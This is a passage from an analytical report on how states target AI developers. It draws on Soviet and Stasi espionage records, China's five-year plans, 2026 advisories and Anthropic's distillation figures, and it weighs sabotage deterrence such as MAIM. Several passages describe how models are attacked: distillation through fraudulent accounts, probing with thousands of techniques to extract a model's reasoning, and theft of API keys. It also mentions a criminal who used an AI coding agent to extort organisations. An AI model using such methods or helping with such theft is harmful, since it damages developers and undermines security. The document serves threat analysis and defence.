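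The Soviets also seem to have used their spies for the most valuable technology. Soviet and allied intelligence services met 60% to 70% of the requests that the programme fully satisfied, but they had a part in about 90% of the acquisitions the Soviets judged most significant. Academic exchanges and other open collectors met about 20% of the requests and supplied only about 5% of the most significant material. This fits the rule that a state uses more expensive methods for more valuable targets. However, the Soviets judged significance after seeing the material, so spies may also have brought back better material whatever they were sent to find.

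We can't tell from the programme's growth whether higher savings led to more requests or the reverse. Requests grew by about 15% a year, and the savings that Soviet managers recorded doubled between 1976 and 1980. If we take those savings as a measure of value, the elasticity of requests with respect to value is about 0.8. But the savings came from technology that the programme had already acquired, so more collection would have raised them even if each item's value had stayed the same.

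The savings figures also miss much of what the Soviets gained. Soviet managers counted mainly the research labour saved. Documents on the American F-18 fighter's radar, for example, saved some five years of development and more than a thousand man-years of work. Recorded savings came to 1.4 billion rubles from 1976 to 1980, while the VPK's fund for those years was about 2.5 billion. The VPK may not have spent the whole fund, but the comparison suggests that it was paying for more than lower research costs. According to a text published by the Congressional Research Service (1982), the programme gave top priority to military industry, so better weapons were presumably worth more than the labour saved. Valuing a stolen AI model only by the training costs it saved could similarly understate what the thief gained.

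The programme was already obtaining as much as it could. In the early 1980s the VPK issued more than 3,500 requests a year, and its collectors met about a third of them, wholly or in part, while the rest stayed on the list. If every request had the same one-in-three chance each year, collectors would meet about 70% within three years, but the true share was probably lower because the remaining requests were likely to be harder. The programme's capacity also grew, and it fully met about 50% more requests each year in the early 1980s than in the late 1970s. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Moscow's Technology Parasites*, the effort had been growing steadily since the late 1960s. A ceiling on attacks that holds this year may therefore be too low for a forecast ten years ahead.

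Before 1980, the Soviets openly bought hundreds of tons of electronics-grade silicon. When Western governments restricted its sale, the Soviets turned to middlemen who disguised its destination. Losing the legal supply made illegal acquisition more valuable, just as limits on distillation make stealing a model more valuable.

Sources agree less about how much the acquisitions helped. The Office of the Secretary of Defense wrote that virtually every Soviet military research project benefited, though it was also arguing for tighter export controls. The Diplomat's *How does industrial espionage affect economic growth?* (2017) says that Soviet acquisitions often led to technical dead ends. Both could be true, since only about 20% of the documents and half of the equipment went into military research projects. The VPK kept asking for more, and what it believed about the acquisitions' value matters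 more for the attack rate than how much they actually helped.

### East Germany's informants

Data from East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, allow a much stronger test. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) uses a Stasi database that recorded 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information from informants in the West between 1968 and 1989. Each entry has a date, a source and a list of keywords. The paper uses the 2,000 most common keywords to match 151,627 entries to 16 sectors of the economy.

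Computers and electronics attracted the most effort, with about 100,000 reports, or two thirds of the total. Chemicals came next with about 33,000. Energy and water supply had about 23,000, as did machine building. A report could count towards several sectors. East Germany's leaders had decided in the 1970s to make the country a world leader in computing, and the reports reflected that goal.

Glitz and Meyersson measured the benefit by total factor productivity, which is how much a sector produces from a given amount of labour and capital. They compared the number of reports a sector received over three years, relative to its output, with the change in its productivity gap with West Germany over the next three years. They controlled for patents, the initial size of the gap, and lasting differences between sectors. An extra 1.4 reports per million euros of output (one standard deviation) cut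 the ratio of West to East German productivity by about 7%.

The Stasi might have sent informants to sectors it already expected to catch up or fall behind, which would distort this estimate. The economists therefore made two further estimates. One used only the reports expected from informants already active in 1970, and the other used the gaps left when productive informants stopped reporting. Both estimates were larger. The reports had no clear effect on the productivity of 18 other developed countries relative to West Germany, which is what one would expect if the benefit came from espionage.

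In the *American Economic Review*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) estimated that without espionage, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower by the end of the Cold War. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) puts the benefit at about €10 billion a year, while the 2017 version of Glitz and Meyersson's paper had put it at €4.6 billion. The estimate doubled between versions even though it drew on one of the best espionage archives in existence, so any estimate of a stolen AI model's value would probably be imprecise too.

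The Stasi did not concentrate its effort in the sectors where each report brought the most economic benefit. Glitz and Meyersson found that the benefit per report was largest in sectors where East Germany was already close to West Germany, presumably because its engineers could use what they received. In electronics, West German productivity was 376% higher than East German productivity in 1972 and 416% higher in 1989, though the 2017 estimates suggest the gap would have reached 562% without espionage. East Germany's leaders may have had military or political reasons to value electronics so highly, or they may have overestimated how much they could absorb. In either case, their speeches would have been a better guide to the Stasi's targets than the true economic return in each sector.

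The Stasi's figures suggest a weaker response to value than the VPK's do. The Stasi estimated the yearly benefit of its technical espionage at about 300 million East German marks in the 1970s and more than 1.5 billion at the end of the 1980s. Over roughly the same period, the number of reports rose from an average of about 8,800 a year to 15,658. Dividing the two growth rates as before gives an elasticity of about 0.36, but the benefits themselves resulted from the reports. Report counts also measure successes, so they give little indication of how many attempts failed.

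Money probably did not limit the Stasi's spying. Its foreign intelligence branch had a yearly operating budget of 17.5 million East German and 13.5 million West German marks at the end of the 1980s, according to its last head. The 2017 estimate of the benefit, 7.3 billion West German marks, is more than 200 times that budget, even counting the two currencies as equal. A state with such a high return should have spent more, unless it could not find more people with the right access.

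The evidence on informants supports that explanation. Half of the 2,968 informants in the database supplied four reports or fewer, while the most productive supplied 5,344. The Stasi rated only 2.8% of the reports it graded "very valuable", and these accounted for much of the measured gain in productivity. Another average informant might therefore have added very little. For AI, this implies that one well-placed employee could matter more than a large rise in the number of theft attempts.

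The Stasi was also slow to redirect its informants. Most had technical training in one field and long careers at one company, so the Stasi changed its targets mainly by recruiting new people. Where its informants had worked in 1970 was a good predictor of where its reports came from years later. Even a specific order took time. In November 1986 the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi to deliver documents and samples of the one-megabit memory chip in 1987. Deliveries that partly met the request arrived 18 to 22 months later, between May and September 1988.

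East Germany could accept such a delay because it was years behind and could still use the chip design when it arrived. A stolen AI model would probably have lost its lead long before then, so the East German case is more like stealing algorithmic insights that remain useful for two years than stealing weights.

Glitz and Meyersson say that East Germany relied more heavily on espionage as the West tightened its trade embargo, especially after 1981. Reports rose by 84% from 1981 to 1988. Akoto (2025), in *Blocking Exports and Raising Tariffs is a Bad Defense Against Cyber Espionage*, argues that American attempts to cut trade ties with China may similarly lead to more state hacking. The East German figures fit this argument but do not prove it, because the leadership's computer programme was growing at the same time. The reports were also no more useful in sectors where East Germany imported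 much less than West Germany.

Espionage may also have made East Germany more dependent on it. Sectors that received more reports went on to file fewer patents, which suggests that stolen technology replaced some of their own research. A state that came to rely on stolen AI models might likewise keep trying to steal them, even if each new model were worth no more than the last.

### Spying on the atomic bomb

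The VPK and the Stasi mostly sought technology that already worked, but Soviet spies began pursuing the atomic bomb almost four years before the first test explosion, in New Mexico in July 1945, showed that it worked. In the autumn of 1941, Soviet intelligence in London obtained a secret British report that concluded a uranium bomb was feasible. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British project, began passing information to the Soviets the same year.

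Secrecy was a clue to the bomb's value. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin urging him to start work on a bomb. An AI developer that abruptly stopped publishing in one area might give a foreign intelligence service a similar hint.

Historians have identified only four Soviet spies at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb: Fuchs, Theodore Hall, David Greenglass and Oscar Seborer. Fuchs and Hall, who probably gave the most valuable information, both volunteered. The number of spies therefore depended partly on how many scientists sympathised with the Soviet Union, so it is a poor measure of Soviet intelligence's effort. An AI developer could likewise lose secrets to a volunteer even if no state had increased its effort.

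The Soviet government restarted uranium research in late 1942 and put the physicist Igor Kurchatov in charge of it in early 1943, but the bomb project stayed small during the war. Stalin gave it sweeping powers and resources only in August 1945, two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima. The first Soviet bomb, which closely copied the American plutonium design, exploded in August 1949.

The Soviet Union responded to the bomb's potential value in two stages. Collecting secrets was cheap, so a modest chance that the bomb would work was enough to justify it. Building reactors and factories was very expensive, so Soviet leaders waited for proof that the bomb worked before committing fully. A state might likewise try to place people inside developers of advanced AI years before it was willing to build the data centres needed to use what they obtained. Analysts who took the lack of such data centres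 as a sign of low interest would notice the espionage too late.

It is risky to generalise from this case, since historians study it closely because the bomb worked and the spies succeeded. States have presumably also spied on projects that came to nothing, but those efforts are much less well known. Counting only the successes would make intelligence services seem better than they are at recognising a valuable technology early. The record is also still incomplete. Glitz and Meyersson write that the Stasi database survived only through a stroke of luck. Researchers publicly identified Seborer only in 2019, more than 70 years after he had worked at Los Alamos. Reliable counts of today's attempts to steal AI models could take just as long to appear.

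### Do Chinese plans name the next targets?

Analysts cannot see any intelligence service's current target list, but China publishes its industrial priorities. In 2017 its government set a goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 listed AI first among frontier technologies. In October 2025 the Communist Party's recommendations for the next plan, which began in 2026, called for an "AI Plus" programme to spread AI throughout the economy.

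Several analysts treat China's five-year plans as lists of targets. In CIO's *China's next five-year plan offers preview of cybersecurity targets*, Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike called an earlier plan "effectively a road-map of everything China was going to target". The Strategist's *Wondering where China's cyber effort will go next?* (2026) recommends using the plans to prepare for intrusions, because they show where the government wants to close gaps and depend less on foreigners. Based on the new plan, PolySwarm's *Capability Gaps as Targets* (2026) expects Chinese hackers to target AI, among other sectors.

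The evidence for the link is mostly examples. The article *'Techno-pilfering' of IP between the lines of China's five year plan* notes that the plan for 2011 to 2015 emphasised energy, healthcare and steel. In those years, hackers whom American officials linked to the Chinese state broke into Westinghouse Electric, the medical device company Medtronic, and US Steel.

These matches would be more convincing if the plans were narrower. PolySwarm's forecast covers nine sectors, including healthcare, telecommunications, defence and critical infrastructure. Suppose the sectors in a plan contain 60% of all the companies worth hacking. If hackers chose three of those companies at random, all three would fit the plan 22% of the time.

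Collections of cases can also build the link between espionage and industrial policy into their data. The *Repository of Cases* from ASPI, an Australian research institute, scores confidence that an intrusion was economic espionage. One case involving the Chinese group APT10 received ten points out of 12. Five of those points came from criteria that refer to the state's industrial policy, such as whether the stolen data probably served it. If a researcher used these scores to select cases and then found that espionage follows industrial policy, the selection would partly explain the finding.

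A proper test would compare the change in intrusions in newly named sectors with the change in all other sectors, including those that no plan mentions. Researchers would also have to decide which intrusions were espionage without looking at the plan. AI would still be difficult to test. China had named it as a priority long before 2026, so comparing intrusions before and after the new plan would not isolate the effect of naming it. The sector has also grown so fast that the number of companies to attack would have risen under any plan.

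*Who spies on whom?* (Akoto 2024) studies a related question more systematically and finds that economic espionage by hacking tends to be prevalent between countries with similar products and manufacturing. If states stole mainly to fill gaps, it should be most common between countries that make different things. The pattern may arise because, as the Stasi study suggests, a country gains more from secrets in fields where it is already competent. China's investment in its own AI laboratories may therefore both weaken and strengthen its incentive to steal. Better Chinese models reduce the lead China would gain from a stolen one, but better engineers and more data centres allow it to use more of what a stolen model offers.

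Even a plan that reliably named targets would provide little evidence about elasticity. A sector is either on the list or not, so the plan could at most show that a state had crossed a threshold. Being listed also doesn't guarantee that a sector will receive more effort. If a plan raises the value of nine sectors at once, a state with a fixed number of hacking teams may divide them much as before.

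How quickly a state can move from a plan to an attack depends on the capabilities it already has. *William Akoto, Cyber Conflict as Statecraft* (American University, 2026) summarises Akoto's argument that states conduct cyber operations persistently only after meeting high fixed costs and building strong technical and organisational capabilities. China did both long ago and could direct existing teams at AI developers as soon as its leaders gave the order, whereas a country setting up its first cyber unit might need years.

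## Do official warnings and reported incidents show that targeting has risen?

China's published plans show which technologies its government wants, but not how hard its spies are working to get them. Intelligence agencies and AI developers have more direct evidence, and they published a good deal of it in 2026. Their statements cover what a state wants, its attempts to get it, and what it obtained, but only the attempts bear directly on the attack rate, λ. Judging by these statements, distillation by Chinese companies has probably risen steeply, but it is unclear whether any state is trying more often to steal model weights.

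### What the agencies have claimed

The earliest of these warnings hardly distinguished AI from other technology. In July 2022 the heads of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, and the FBI told businesses working on AI or other advanced research that the Chinese Communist Party was probably interested in their know-how. In October 2023 the intelligence chiefs of the Five Eyes alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) met in California. MI5's head, Ken McCallum, said there that suspected Chinese agents had approached more than 20,000 people in Britain, according to City AM's *MI5 boss warns British businesses over Chinese spying risk*. He also said that more than 20 Chinese companies had considered or attempted using investment to gain access to sensitive British technology. Fudzilla's *Chinese spooks use LinkedIn to nick Brit tech* quotes him as saying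 that covert activity was "increasingly" aimed at start-ups and academic research.

McCallum claimed a rise, but a total of 20,000 approaches does not show one without an earlier total to compare it with. The figure for companies also combines those that only considered investing with those that tried to.

The American agencies' latest annual threat assessment, from March 2026, emphasises AI but gives limited support to the idea that targeting has risen. Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, summarised it for a Senate committee in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (2026). She called China the most capable competitor in AI and said that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea would "continue" to try to break into government and private networks, which implies persistence but not necessarily growth. She did not mention the theft of AI models. Defense One's *US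 intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) found that the written assessment treats AI far more prominently than the 2024 and 2025 editions did, but mainly as a force in war and economic competition.

Press reports can also attribute an attack to a state when officials did not. Gabbard attributed an extortion campaign of August 2025 only to "cyber actors", but Defense One called it "China-run". The campaign was probably the work of the lone criminal, mentioned earlier, who used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations. A researcher who built a dataset from news stories would have recorded a Chinese operation that Gabbard never alleged.

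The first White House warning specifically about copying AI models came on 23 April 2026, when the science adviser Michael Kratsios sent a memorandum, NSTM-4, to the heads of government agencies. PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (2026) quotes him as accusing entities "principally based in China" of distilling American models in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* described the accused as "China-backed", although Kratsios' phrase refers only to where they are based, not to who directs them. Kratsios also argued that companies relying on distillation should have little confidence in the resulting models. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai replied that the American campaign against distillation reflected unease about China's progress, especially in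 open-source models. That may explain why the memo was published, but it doesn't address the allegation.

On 8 September the NSA, CISA and the FBI issued their joint advisory, AA26-251A, naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The title announced by the NSA refers to "China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies", not the Chinese government. The agencies alleged that these companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies presented no direct evidence of state direction. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* read the advisory as describing tacit encouragement. That is a stronger claim than awareness, because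 a government can know about a practice and let it continue without encouraging it.

The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that Liu Chang, a Chinese embassy spokesman, dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

If the advisory's starting date of late 2024 is right, the White House warned of the campaigns about a year and a half after they began, and part of the apparent surge in 2026 is earlier activity reported late.

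MI5's alert of 30 September 2026 makes the most direct link to an intelligence service. The Straits Times' *Britain accuses China of using academics to spy on AI* reports that MI5 accused the China General Technology Research Institute of funding research to improve the espionage technology of China's Ministry of State Security. More than 100 academics in Britain had contributed to the institute's projects, on subjects including AI, cybersecurity and ways of hiding messages. MI5 thought many of them had done so in good faith. If MI5 is right, the ministry was buying expertise that helps it spy, which is different from stealing a developer's models. This was the first such alert MI5 had published on its own, so there are no earlier ones to compare it with.

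China has rejected these British accusations as a group. Beijing called earlier ones unfounded, and its London embassy said a June Five Eyes warning about Chinese spies recruiting through online job platforms was "entirely fabricated". Outsiders can check little in blanket denials like these or in allegations whose evidence remains secret.

### Has distillation really grown ninefold?

Distillation is the only method with published figures for several periods in 2026, because developers can count the queries they receive. The first row below comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) and the last from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The middle row comes from Anthropic's letter to American senators, as summarised in ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Largest AI Distillation Attack to Date* (2026). An exchange is one prompt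 and the model's answer.

| Disclosed | Accused | Exchanges with Claude | Period | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | Over 16 million | Weeks to months | About 24,000 |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | Nearly 29 million | 22 April to 5 June | About 25,000 |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | More than 3,500 at the peak |

The last total is more than nine times the first, but this doesn't mean that attacks rose ninefold. The February figure covers three companies over periods of different lengths, and MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of its 16 million exchanges, while DeepSeek accounted for only about 150,000. The total therefore depends heavily on whether one or two large campaigns were running at the time.

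The two figures for Alibaba allow a better comparison, although they can't be added together because both cover 1 May to 5 June. Even if all 29 million exchanges in the June count fell within that overlap, another 122 million must have come between 6 June and 31 July. That is about 2.2 million a day, compared with an average of 640,000 a day over the period Anthropic described to the senators. On these figures, Alibaba's daily use of Claude more than tripled within weeks.

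The accounts column suggests caution about that result. Anthropic linked about 25,000 accounts to Alibaba in June, but in September it described one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts and a peak involving more than 3,500, so the two disclosures may not have counted the same things. Anthropic may also have learned to recognise more of Alibaba's traffic in the meantime, in which case better detection explains some of the increase. The number of accounts is no better as a measure of effort, because each account carried around 850 exchanges in a single day at the peak, while the average account in the February disclosure carried about 670 in total.

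Counting organisations gives a much smaller rise. Anthropic accused three laboratories in February and said in September that it had since found attacks by seven, including at least two of the original three. If the two disclosures covered equally long periods and the rate of campaigns had not changed, seven or more of the ten campaigns would fall in the later period about 17% of the time. Chance is much less likely to explain the rise in exchanges, but the number of exchanges measures the size of a few campaigns and is weak evidence of how many there were.

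Exchange counts also measure different things at different companies. Anthropic reported that Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi passed conversations with their own users to Claude and trained on the answers. Their traffic to Claude would grow as they gained customers, even if they put no more effort into copying it. Anthropic also said that some laboratories bought resellers' records of other people's conversations with American models, which gave them more material without adding to their own traffic.

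### What the distillers obtained

The evidence that distillation worked is weaker than the evidence that companies tried it. Anthropic described a test in which one laboratory sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. Most failed, but the laboratory used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. The test would suggest a very low success probability, p, if each request counted as an attempt, but it succeeded if the whole test counted as one attempt to find a working method.

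Anthropic says Alibaba used the answers it collected to train three versions of its Qwen models. The American agencies alleged that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Fable 5, Anthropic's most advanced model on general sale at the time. But Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Fox News in February that the company could not precisely measure how much the laboratories had gained, though he called the gains "substantial". Nobody can separate the effect of distillation from that of the laboratories' own research without knowing how the models would have turned out otherwise.

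According to SecureWorld, the agencies link DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models to data from several American models, including Claude 3.7 and GPT-5. DeepSeek released the first versions of V3 and R1, which made it famous, before Claude 3.7 or GPT-5 was available, so the allegation that it distilled those two models can only apply to later versions.

Exchange counts may become an even less reliable measure of distillers' success. The agencies advised developers to give suspected distillers subtly worse answers without telling them. If developers follow that advice, a distiller could send more queries but learn less from them.

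### How far was a state involved?

In February, Anthropic said it had no evidence that the Chinese government directly coordinated the three campaigns, Fox News reported. The company added that services reselling access to American models operate openly in China. That month, Google described campaigns of more than 100,000 prompts against Gemini and attributed them to both private companies and state-aligned actors. By September, the American agencies said that Beijing probably knew, but they did not accuse it of giving orders.

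Most of these campaigns may have been purely commercial, so they shouldn't be included in a state's attack rate. Anthropic also doesn't offer commercial access to Claude in China, so even a Chinese business that only wants help with its software needs an intermediary or a false account. Stricter access rules can increase the number of fraudulent accounts even if what users want hasn't changed.

The agencies' advisory is only partly independent of Anthropic's accusations. Both describe MiniMax redirecting its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours, and SecureWorld says the agencies cited industry disclosures about networks of fraudulent accounts. The agencies may have confirmed these claims with secret intelligence, but treating the two documents as separate confirmations could count the same evidence twice. Anthropic also supports controls on chip exports to China and argued in its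 February disclosure that the campaigns strengthened the case for them. Its interest in the policy debate is a reason to seek an outside check of its figures, but not to dismiss them.

### Phishing and break-ins

Most known state hacking related to AI has targeted something other than frontier weights. *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026), published on 1 October by the security company Proofpoint, describes a group called TA419 that used impersonation to get into American AI policy circles. Proofpoint considers the group aligned with China. People who work on AI policy may know about planned export controls or the government's dealings with developers, but few of them could reach a developer's weights. The campaign is good evidence that someone aligned with China wants to know what American policymakers are planning, but it doesn't count as an attempted theft of a model.

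The hackers resembling Russia's Midnight Blizzard stole AI-related technology from drone makers. They took a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the system was built. Anthropic found that the group had targeted more than 20 organisations. The types Anthropic listed included ministries, embassies, think tanks and defence companies, but not AI developers. A count limited to attacks on frontier developers would exclude this kind of response to AI's growing military value.

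These cases can't be used to calculate a yearly rate, because Anthropic chose them for being notable and new and says they aren't typical of the misuse it sees. A rise in the number of notable cases might reflect more attacks, more staff looking for attacks, or a lower threshold for publishing.

It is also becoming harder to tell whether a state is behind an attack. Anthropic argues that a sophisticated operation no longer reliably indicates a well-resourced state, because AI lets individuals do work that once needed a skilled team. Future criminal break-ins at AI companies may therefore look like state operations. In one criminal campaign, attackers stole the keys that companies used to pay for AI services and used one of them for about three weeks. Such thefts let attackers use a model at someone else's expense but don't help them get its weights, yet they would add to a count of "AI-related"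 incidents.

### People with access

Court cases provide better evidence about individual insiders, but they arrive late. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies (reported by Axios). A jury convicted him in January 2026 of theft of trade secrets and economic espionage. Economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agents, but not that a government asked for it, so the verdict does not establish whether a government initiated the theft.

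Ding's case is evidence of a successful theft, though what he took was closer to algorithmic insights than to a finished model's weights. It is not evidence of a rise in 2026, because the theft happened before the indictment. The number of convictions each year depends as much on how quickly courts work as on how much theft occurs.

Prosecutors in the Alfozan case brought no charge of acting for a state. The case belongs in a record of insider risks, but counting it as an attack by a foreign government would require evidence beyond the charges. Excluding all such cases could undercount state attacks, because prosecutors charge only what they can prove and intelligence services try to hide their involvement.

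The New York Times reported in December 2026 on suspected honey traps, in which someone uses a romantic or sexual relationship to obtain secrets. Such suspicions can easily be wrong. Suppose that one in every 1,000 new relationships among a developer's staff is a trap, and that its security team flags 90% of the traps and 5% of the genuine relationships. Fewer than 2% of the flagged relationships would be traps. If news reports made the team suspicious enough to flag 10% of genuine relationships, the number of suspected cases would nearly double with no increase in actual traps.

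A successful honey trap may also never be noticed. The true number could be higher or lower than the number suspected, and a first prominent report gives no rate to compare with earlier years.

### Government counts that disagree

The available official statistics conflict on whether foreign targeting has risen, though they should be less selective than press reports. American defence counterintelligence counted about 2,900 incidents in its latest year, up 7% from 2,700 the year before. Over the same period, reports of suspicious contacts fell 31%, from about 32,000 to 22,000.

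Both could be accurate. If every incident came from a contact report, the share of reports that became incidents would have risen from about 8% to 13%. Companies might have stopped reporting trivial approaches, or investigators might have become better at recognising serious ones. Foreign services might also have made fewer but better-prepared approaches, which would mean a lower λ and more effort behind each attempt, e. We can't tell from the totals alone which of these happened.

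If the incidents were independent, chance would be unlikely to explain the rise, because a difference of 200 is more than two and a half times the usual random variation between counts of this size. But a single campaign can produce dozens of incidents, which makes the total vary much more from year to year.

Neither series covers only AI companies, so a large change in how often they are targeted could easily go unnoticed in the total. Suppose AI developers accounted for 20 of the 2,700 incidents in the first year and attacks on them then tripled. The extra 40 incidents would raise the national total by only 1.5%. The total could also stay flat or fall while a few developers were targeted much more heavily, particularly if a state was moving teams to them from other targets.

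### More valuable models or easier copying?

The strongest evidence of a rise is Alibaba's traffic in the summer of 2026. There is also reasonable evidence that Chinese intelligence wants AI expertise and information about American AI policy, but there are no comparable earlier figures to establish a trend. The public record contains no usable count of attempts to copy frontier weights, and it would look much the same whether such attempts had doubled since 2023 or stayed constant and well hidden.

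Rising value is a plausible cause of the growth in distillation, but several other changes happened at the same time. SecureWorld describes a grey market that resells access to American models at a fraction of the official price, so collecting a million answers may have become cheaper. More Chinese laboratories can now make good use of the answers. Developers have also become better at detecting distillation, and they may improve further because Kratsios promised in April to share intelligence about the distillers' tactics with American companies. This sharing could have caused some of the later increase in reported campaigns by helping developers recognise them.

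Politics also affects what governments publish and when. Kratsios issued his memo shortly before President Trump was due in Beijing, and SecureWorld notes that the September advisory was part of a wider government effort against distillation. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that by July officials were trying to separate that effort from their support for open-weight models, and had accused Moonshot of copying Fable. A government preparing new measures has more reason to publish what its agencies know, including what they have known for some time.

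One episode isolates the effect of a model's value fairly well. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. MiniMax's methods, Anthropic's detection and the political climate can't have changed much in a day, so the better model is the most likely reason for the switch. MiniMax could move this quickly because it already had its accounts and software in place, whereas a state might need a year or more to prepare a break-in.

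But MiniMax was choosing between models, and Anthropic didn't say whether MiniMax's total traffic rose. If the total stayed the same, MiniMax had moved its effort without increasing it, as a state with a fixed number of teams would. The episode is therefore good evidence that distillers target the most valuable model they can reach, but it reveals little about ε, the elasticity of their total effort.

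Reports of distillation also depend on which models attackers can reach. In September, Anthropic said it had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or its successor, Mythos 5, neither of which is available to the general public. Someone who counted only distillation attempts might conclude that nobody wanted some of Anthropic's most capable models. A state that wanted one would have to break in or recruit an insider, and outsiders are least likely to hear about those attempts.

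## Would a model of decisive military value bring more theft, sabotage or restraint?

If a model gave its owner a lasting military or economic lead, every rival would have reason both to steal it and to fear how the owner might use it. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, call such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that the owner could get its way in every area of power indefinitely. It might come from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most mental work, or from superintelligence, which would far surpass them. Patell and Guest think it is not at all clear that such an advantage is possible.

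A state that feared a model of decisive military value could try much harder to steal it, try to sabotage the project, or hold back. More effort at theft could push the attack rate λ past the ceiling that earlier operations suggest. If the state turned to sabotage, attempts at theft would peak and then fall, but the developer would still be in danger. If it held back, attempts would level off even as the model's value kept rising.

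### Effort beyond any precedent

Some AI safety researchers argue that even SL5, RAND's highest security level, would soon be too low. They say that once AI makes research ten times faster, a developer needs SL5 for its weights and, shortly afterwards, for its algorithmic insights. The developer would also have to stop intruders from running the model on its computers, because a state short of chips could use the model that way without stealing a copy. SL5 is meant to withstand $1 billion operations, but a state that thought its survival was at stake might spend far more.

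The earlier contest model, in which the chance of success is e/(e + d), shows how much this could matter. Suppose a $1 billion operation has a 15% chance of success against a given defence. The defence strength d is then about $5.7 billion, and a $10 billion operation would succeed 64% of the time. Spending $10 billion would be the state's best choice if the model were worth about $43 billion to it. That is a high value for a model with a four-month lead, but a very low one for lasting military dominance.

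A state can find money more easily than specialists, though. An operation ten times the size of the largest on RAND's scale would need 10,000 specialists, and a state could hardly train that many before the model lost its lead.

Others doubt that any developer could reach SL5. They argue that nobody can protect a file in daily use from a top-priority state operation for two years, and that the isolation required would practically shut the developer down. If they are right, a state would not need unprecedented effort to steal a model, and developers and governments should prepare for what happens after a theft.

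### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Stealing a model may not be enough for a state that is far behind. If the leading developer has handed its research over to AI, the developer may have a better model before the state gets the stolen one working. The state might then prefer to slow the developer down.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to sabotage rivals' AI projects and propose a system of deterrence based on this, called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. They reason that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival whether the rival controlled it or lost control of it. States would therefore disable projects that looked like a bid for dominance, by covertly spoiling training runs or, at the extreme, damaging data centres. If every power expected such sabotage, none would make a bid for dominance.

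MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, but MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds, while nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare MAIM to American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that a regime of this kind may be the default, and cites the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work and American cyberattacks on North Korea's programme as other precedents. States do sabotage weapons projects that frighten them, but neither Germany nor Iran could respond with nuclear weapons, as both the United States and China could.

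Critics doubt that the threat is credible. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. But Hendrycks and Khoja point out that large data centres are hard to put underground, that most developers have lax security, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. This is stronger evidence that a state could delay a project than that it could end one, though a delay might be enough if the state only needed time to catch up.

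States would also struggle to know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that observing a rival's progress reliably is harder than MAIM's inventors acknowledge. Mazarr sees no obvious threshold for an attack and fears that each side would watch the other with near paranoia. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully autonomous AI research, which they call an "intelligence recursion", as the threshold. Another critic, David Abecassis, objects that a recursion could be over within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years. If Abecassis is right, a state would need to break into the developer's systems long before deciding whether to sabotage them.

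Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argue that a state that stops its own project to avoid sabotage loses about as much as it would if a rival sabotaged the project, so it may as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still make the state spend money on protection and might steer it away from the riskiest methods. They also say that MAIM works even if nobody can tell who carried out the sabotage, which fits badly with their claim that early attacks would warn a rival that it had crossed a line. A developer whose training run failed for no known reason might not realise that the failure was a warning.

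Hendrycks and Khoja say that many of these complaints apply to any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They agree with their critics that poor information could lead a frightened state to attack early, which matters more for forecasting attacks than whether MAIM is good policy. By contrast, Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider war unlikely in absolute terms. They think a state would be more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. If so, a state that stole a decisive model could provoke the country that had just lost its monopoly. Sabotage could still be likely even if war is not, because covert sabotage need not lead to war.

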